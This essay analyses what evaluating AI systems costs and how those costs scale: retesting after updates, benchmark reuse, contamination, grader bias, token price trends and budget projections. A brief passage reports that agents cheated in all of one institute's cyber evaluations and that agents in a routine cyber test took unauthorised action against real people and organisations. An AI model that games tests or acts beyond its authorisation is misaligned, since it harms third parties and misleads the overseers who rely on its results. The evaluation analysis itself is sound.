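More than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system, according to a finding cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026). Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits of how parts work together, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Faults can arise between components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several systems. Aviation regulators require evidence at the level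 where a fault would occur, so a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 partly to failures of this kind. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it caused.

For the 20 assistants, this favours spending most of the budget on the 400 tests of each system's own parts, and running those tests on the complete assistant. A calendar tool and a model may each work correctly on their own, but the model may still misread the dates the tool returns.

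### Retesting after an update

An evaluation describes the system as it was when it was tested. Repeating every evaluation after each update is wasteful, but evaluators can't rely on an old result indefinitely.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to update their risk assessment when they have grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed.

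Companies have also used numerical triggers for reassessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These thresholds are easy to check, but a new tool can make a system more dangerous without further training. The ARC framework of Liu and colleagues covers that case by calling for reassessment after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools or setting.

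None of these triggers determines which tests to repeat. Software engineers solve a similar problem with *regression test selection*. They record which parts of a program each test uses, and after a change they rerun only the tests that use the changed parts. The method doesn't transfer fully to AI, because every answer passes through the same model and usually the same instructions. It works better for the parts around the model:

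| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model | Shared tests once, then each system's own tests |
| A system's instructions | That system's own tests and a random sample of the shared ones |
| One tool | Tasks that used the tool in earlier runs and a random sample of the rest |
| A safeguard | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look dangerous |
| The mix of users | Tasks for new kinds of use (for familiar ones, new weights may be enough) |

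The last row can save the most. If the agent passes 95% of appointment tasks and 85% of benefits tasks, and appointments fall from 80% to 50% of its work, its expected pass rate falls from 93% to 90%. The department can calculate this without any new runs if the tasks themselves haven't changed.

If the department replaces the appointment agent's calendar tool, which 30 of the 100 tasks use, it can rerun those 30 and ten randomly chosen others six times each. This takes 240 runs and costs $1,488, compared with 600 runs and $3,720 for all 100 tasks. The ten others are necessary because a new tool can change the agent's behaviour on tasks that never needed the old one. For example, the new tool's description might lead the agent to open the calendar when answering a question about benefits.

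For a change that could affect everything, the old results can serve as the cheap scores:

new score = old average on all items + average (new − old result) on a random sample

Suppose the old version passed 90% of 1,000 items, and the department reruns 200 of them after an update. If 4% of the sampled results have changed, using the old results gives the new score on those 1,000 items a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 if the department ignores them. But if 9% or more have changed, using the old results at full weight does not reduce the error. An agent whose results vary from run to run can reach that level of change without any update. The department should therefore measure how often the old version's results change between runs before relying on them.

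### When reuse misleads

A small difference in procedure can change a score more than a new model would. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU depending on the testing software. They also reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones. On one benchmark, a change in the order of the data had led the same software to select different examples. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low but nonzero scores. An average alone would have hidden both problems, and reusing the official records would have carried them into later evaluations.

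Rewording an instruction in a live system can also look minor but have a large effect. In tests by Angell and colleagues, a single rewording of a harmful request made one model far more likely to comply. A random sample of 200 reruns gives a good estimate of the average after an update but could still miss a change like that. High-stakes requests therefore need retesting after every change to a system's instructions, regardless of the sample results.

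Contaminated tests are harder to correct. If test questions end up in a model's training data, the model may answer them correctly without having the skill. Rerunning a random sample from the same test doesn't help, because those questions may have been in the training data too, so the tester needs new questions of the same kind. If a model passes 90% of the old questions and 70% of 50 new ones, the gap is about three standard errors and probably isn't luck. The new questions could be harder, so it makes sense to try them on an older model that finished training before the test was published. Sharing results makes contamination more likely when the shared files contain the questions. Organisations can reduce that risk by publishing only the scores and settings and giving other testers the full records under an agreement.

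Graders can also be biased towards certain models. They may give higher scores to longer answers, the first of two answers or answers from their own model family. Liu, Zou and colleagues reduced the effect of order by having the grader judge each pair in both orders and averaging the scores, but bias towards a family has no such simple remedy. If a grader adds 4 points to the scores of models in its own family, it will rank one of them above an equally good model from another family, however many answers it grades. A correction measured on the other model does not reduce this 4-point gap.

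Each system therefore needs its own sample of human reviews when the comparison matters. With the spread of 0.2 used above, measuring how much a grader's bias differs between two systems, with a standard error of 2 points, takes 200 human reviews per system, or $8,000 in total. For a minor purchase, it is cheaper to use a grader unrelated to either system and treat a narrow lead as a tie.

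## Whether evaluation costs grow faster than deployment

Reusing results lowers this year's bill, but a budget holder also has to plan for next year, when there will probably be more systems, newer models and longer tasks. The computing part of the bill is

computing cost = systems × versions of each × runs per version × tokens per run × price per token

Because these factors multiply, their yearly changes multiply too. Suppose a department has 1.5 times as many systems next year and updates them as often as before. It does the same number of runs, but each uses twice as many tokens at half the price per token. Its computing cost grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Staff time and the cost of building tests are additional, and cheaper tokens don't reduce either.

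Deployment can mean the number of people who use AI, the number of tokens that models process, the revenue from that use, or the number of separate systems. These can grow at very different rates. If a company replaces one assistant for 100,000 employees with 100 specialised assistants for 1,000 employees each, it has the same number of users but 100 times as many systems to test.

### The same test for a hundred users or a billion

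Testing a new version before release costs about the same however many people will use it. For the Veterans Affairs appointment agent, the first evaluation costs $59,320 and each later one on the same tasks costs $5,320, so testing it every month costs $117,840 in the first year. Suppose that running the agent costs $10 per user per year (an invented figure):

| Users | Running cost per year | Evaluation as a share of running cost |
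|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | 11,784% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 118% |
| 1 million | $10 million | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | $10 billion | 0.001% |

With fewer than about 12,000 users, the department spends more on testing the agent than on running it.

A system with more users should be tested more, but the extra cost is small. Under the detection rule, going from a million users to a billion adds about 690 runs if the fault appears once in 100 runs. At $6.20 per agent run, including review, those runs cost about $4,300.

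The number of test runs needed grows in proportion to use if the goal is to limit the total number of failures. By the rule of three, testing would need as many runs as the system has uses, which is infeasible for a product with billions of them. Limiting the failure rate instead takes the same number of failure-free runs whether the system has ten thousand users or a billion.

### Cheaper answers from more expensive models

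The price of running a model has been falling and rising at the same time, depending on what the tester holds constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% interval |
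|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

These estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. With all models included, prices fell by factors of only 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. The software estimate comes from 13 data points, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

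Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The exact rate at which the best model's cost rose is uncertain because only five to seven data points per benchmark set a new record.

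The two trends roughly cancelled out for someone who tested a typical mix of models. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified once stayed about level, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The cost of running GPQA Diamond rose. The study didn't cover newer agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to cost much more.

A later estimate from the research group Epoch AI shows the price of a fixed level of ability falling faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year on average, but the rate slowed from 75-fold a year when a model first reached a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Prices may fall fastest at first because companies can charge more for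 a new ability until competitors catch up.

An evaluator benefits fully from these price falls only where any sufficiently able model will do, as in grading. Grading a PaperBench attempt with o3-mini cost $66. If the price of that level of ability fell 13-fold in a year, an equally good grader would then cost about $5 per attempt. But testing a particular model means paying that model's price, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the token price of an existing proprietary model.

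In the 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argues that evaluators should pay for expensive tests because prices fall quickly afterwards. A model may need a great deal of computing to show a new ability, but a cheaper model soon makes it available to many more people. An evaluator who skips the expensive test may therefore miss an ability that will be in wide use a year later. If an attack costs $10,000 in computing today, a 13-fold annual fall in price would bring it to about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

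Cottier suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, but gives no calculation. That would be a large part of the American testing centre's $10 million annual budget, but a minor expense for a large developer.

### What an hour of agent work costs

Agents can now complete longer tasks, and it matters to testers whether costs grow in proportion to task length or faster. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), tried to answer this by estimating an hourly cost. He divides the cost of using an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the time a person would need for that task. If an agent costs $20 on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if the agent finishes in five minutes.

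Ord couldn't calculate hourly costs from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps runs going until performance levels off and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. He instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the spending limit. The models' lowest hourly costs on the chart ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350 an hour where their curves levelled off.

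Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that these costs are rising exponentially. Ord cautions that the chart covers few models, that the analysis doesn't plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1. If those estimates were too high, much of the apparent increase could disappear.

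A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to compare the cost of a model's tokens with the cost of a person doing the same task, looking only at tasks that the model completed and whose length was close to its 50% time horizon. For current leading models, the tokens typically cost about 3% as much as the person, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Time horizons also kept doubling about every three months when the calculation counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

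The two analyses differ mainly in which costs they count. Ord's method uses the spending limit at which a model reaches a given horizon. That limit must be high enough for the longest tasks the model can solve, because successes on those tasks also raise the estimated horizon. The reply uses the amount spent on tasks of about the horizon's length. For GPT-5, successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

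The reply is the better evidence about the trend because it covers more models and uses the cost of actual runs. Its 3% figure is too low for an evaluation budget because it counts only successful runs, which may be cheaper, and testers also pay for failed ones. When the reply included failed runs, costs rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. The cost estimates are also approximate, because METR's data doesn't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive ones it writes.

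Even if the ratio stays at 3%, evaluation gets more expensive as tasks get longer. If a person costs $120 an hour, a successful run costs about $7 on a two-hour task and $58 on a 16-hour one. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a tester who keeps choosing tasks at the horizon pays 3.3 times as much per run after a year, or 16 times as much if it doubles every three months. Longer tasks don't explain the increase that Gundlach and colleagues found, because their benchmarks kept the same questions throughout.

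The dollar cost of human comparisons grows even faster. One person's attempt at the 16-hour task costs $1,920, about as much as 33 successful runs by the agent. A tester who wants to know how long people need for each new task has to pay for human attempts before testing any model, and falling token prices don't reduce that cost.

### Cheap runs on an expensive test

The hardest tests don't always cost the most to run. Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50. The median cost of a break-in was $429 with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, so it fell by 61% from one model to the next.

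At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000. But the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The size of the team isn't public, but if three people worked on it full-time at $100 an hour, their time cost about $240,000, or 120 times as much as the runs.

A test like this is good value if evaluators can use it for years. The $240,000 would add $6,000 to the cost of testing each model if they used it on 40 models, but $80,000 if they used it on only three. Evaluators can still use Zero Energy to see which weaker models fail, but they can no longer use it to measure how much better the next leading model is. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

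Other tests have also had short useful lives. AISI reports that a model first completed The Last Ones, its simulation of a weakly defended network, in April 2026, and that the institute has since built a series of harder networks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now master some evaluations within months, though the designers expected them to stay difficult for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. If the useful life of a test falls from two years to six months, the yearly cost of replacing it quadruples, even if each new test costs no more to build than the last.

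Evaluators of the leading models are also using more tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI gave three models, including Claude Mythos Preview, about ten runs each with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. For three older models it averaged 15 runs, but only five of those runs went beyond 10 million tokens. The maximum total per model therefore rose from about 600 million tokens to about 1 billion.

More capable agents also need more supervision. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check whether a success is genuine. In a separate incident, agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations, and such work adds to the fixed cost of every dangerous test.

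### Evaluation compared with training

Evaluation is still a "rounding error" next to the cost of training the largest models, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1% of the training cost. Even spending $5 million on evaluation would add only 5–10% to the cost of training.

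For small models, evaluation can cost more than training, because developers test them repeatedly during training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia, a family of 16 models, with 154 saved versions of each so that others could study how models change as they train. Testing every version means running the same benchmarks 2,464 times. Perlitz and colleagues noted that such testing may cost more than the training.

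The ratio of evaluation to training is even higher for the physics models tested on The Well, where evaluating a design takes 80 times as much GPU time as training one model. If GPU time became cheaper, both costs would fall but the ratio would stay the same.

Researchers can sometimes run tests once and reuse the results. NAS-Bench-101 trained and tested a fixed set of small neural networks, which took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's AI chips. Researchers who compare methods for designing networks can now look up the results instead of running comparisons that would each take 1 to more than 100 GPU-hours. This only works for networks in that set, so a new model without recorded results still has to be tested.

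Outside evaluators, such as institutes and universities, don't share in developers' training budgets. They have to compare the cost of an evaluation with their own budgets, which don't automatically grow when developers train larger models.

### How fast deployment and testing capacity are growing

The number of users has grown more slowly than most other measures of deployment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion across all its products. The increase was at most 50% in just under a year, and the second figure may include people who don't use ChatGPT.

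Computing has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that spending on computing was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures are probably only a rough guide to how much work AI does for users, because some capacity may go unused and the spending also covers training.

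| Measure of deployment | Growth in about a year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | up to 1.5-fold |
| AI uses disclosed by US agencies | 1.7-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| Computing capacity for agents | 4.6-fold |

The figure for US agencies comes from FedScoop's report of a 70% increase in 2025, some of which may be due to better disclosure. This figure is the most relevant measure for a department that has to test every system. Comparable counts of deployed agents are harder to find. AISI has published a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, but the number of agents can't be inferred from the number of tools, because an agent may use dozens of tools and many agents may share one.

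Counts of models depend on what qualifies as a separate model. Batzner and colleagues describe a shared collection of results covering 22,235 models, while AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems in two years, or about 15 a year. The figures aren't comparable because an institute concerned with the most dangerous abilities has no reason to test thousands of weaker models. Developers also release new versions of leading models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in late June 2026, and by mid-November it had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

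Evaluators have added staff too, although the available figures allow only a rough comparison. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has about 100 total staff in 2026. If both numbers counted the same kinds of employees, its staff would have grown about 1.8-fold a year, faster than OpenAI's users but much slower than computing capacity for agents.

The institute's annual budget is about $80 million, based on the reported eight-to-one ratio between its budget and its American counterpart's. Divided among 15 systems a year, that would be about $5 million each. The amount available per system is lower because the institute also pays for research on safeguards, monitoring and alignment. Still, a few thousand dollars for runs on Zero Energy would hardly limit it. Skilled staff, time to build new tests and access to unreleased models are more likely constraints.

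### One year ahead

To see how these trends combine, suppose an evaluator tests two versions of each of ten systems a year, with 600 runs per version at $10 a run. Setup and review cost $8,000 per version, and the evaluator also builds one new test a year for $240,000, the cost assumed for Zero Energy.

In the low projection, most systems move to cheaper models of about the same ability, so the cost per run falls fivefold, the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for a fixed score. The evaluator also halves the number of runs by using a sequential stopping rule. In the high projection, all systems use the newest models, and the cost per run triples, the lower end of the range for the best models. The number of systems grows as fast as the federal list, developers release three versions a year instead of two, each version takes more staff time to review, and the evaluator needs two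 new tests because the old ones become too easy.

| | This year | Next year, low | Next year, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Versions of each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Runs per version | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Cost per run | $10 | $2 | $30 |
| Staff cost per version | $8,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| New tests | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Computing** | $120,000 | $14,400 | $918,000 |
| **Setup and review** | $160,000 | $192,000 | $612,000 |
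| **Building tests** | $240,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| **Total** | **$520,000** | **$446,400** | **$2,010,000** |

The total falls by 14% in the low projection, while every measure of deployment above is growing. In the high projection it grows 3.9-fold, faster than the number of users or federal systems but slower than computing capacity for agents. So even with the same assumptions about testing, whether evaluation costs grow faster than deployment can depend on how one measures deployment.

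The cost per run has the largest effect on the high projection. Lowering it from $30 to $2, with everything else unchanged, reduces the total by about $857,000. Going from three versions a year to two reduces the total by $510,000, and halving the number of runs reduces it by $459,000. The evidence on the cost per run is also the least certain. If that cost increased 18-fold, the upper end of the range for the best models, computing alone would cost $5.5 million.

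In the low projection, building a second test would add $240,000, more than the $202,000 added by raising the cost per run from $2 to $30. An evaluator who must keep up with the strongest models is likely to face both increases together, because old tests are often too easy for the models that cost more to run, but one who tests ordinary products on established models may face neither.

At Veterans Affairs, evaluation costs depend mostly on the number of systems. A 70% increase in that number would raise the cost of testing every system separately from $9.4 million to $16 million. An 18-fold rise in computing costs would add only about $1.9 million to the original $9.4 million, nearly all of which pays for staff. The department could therefore save far more by having similar systems share tests than by waiting for token prices to fall.
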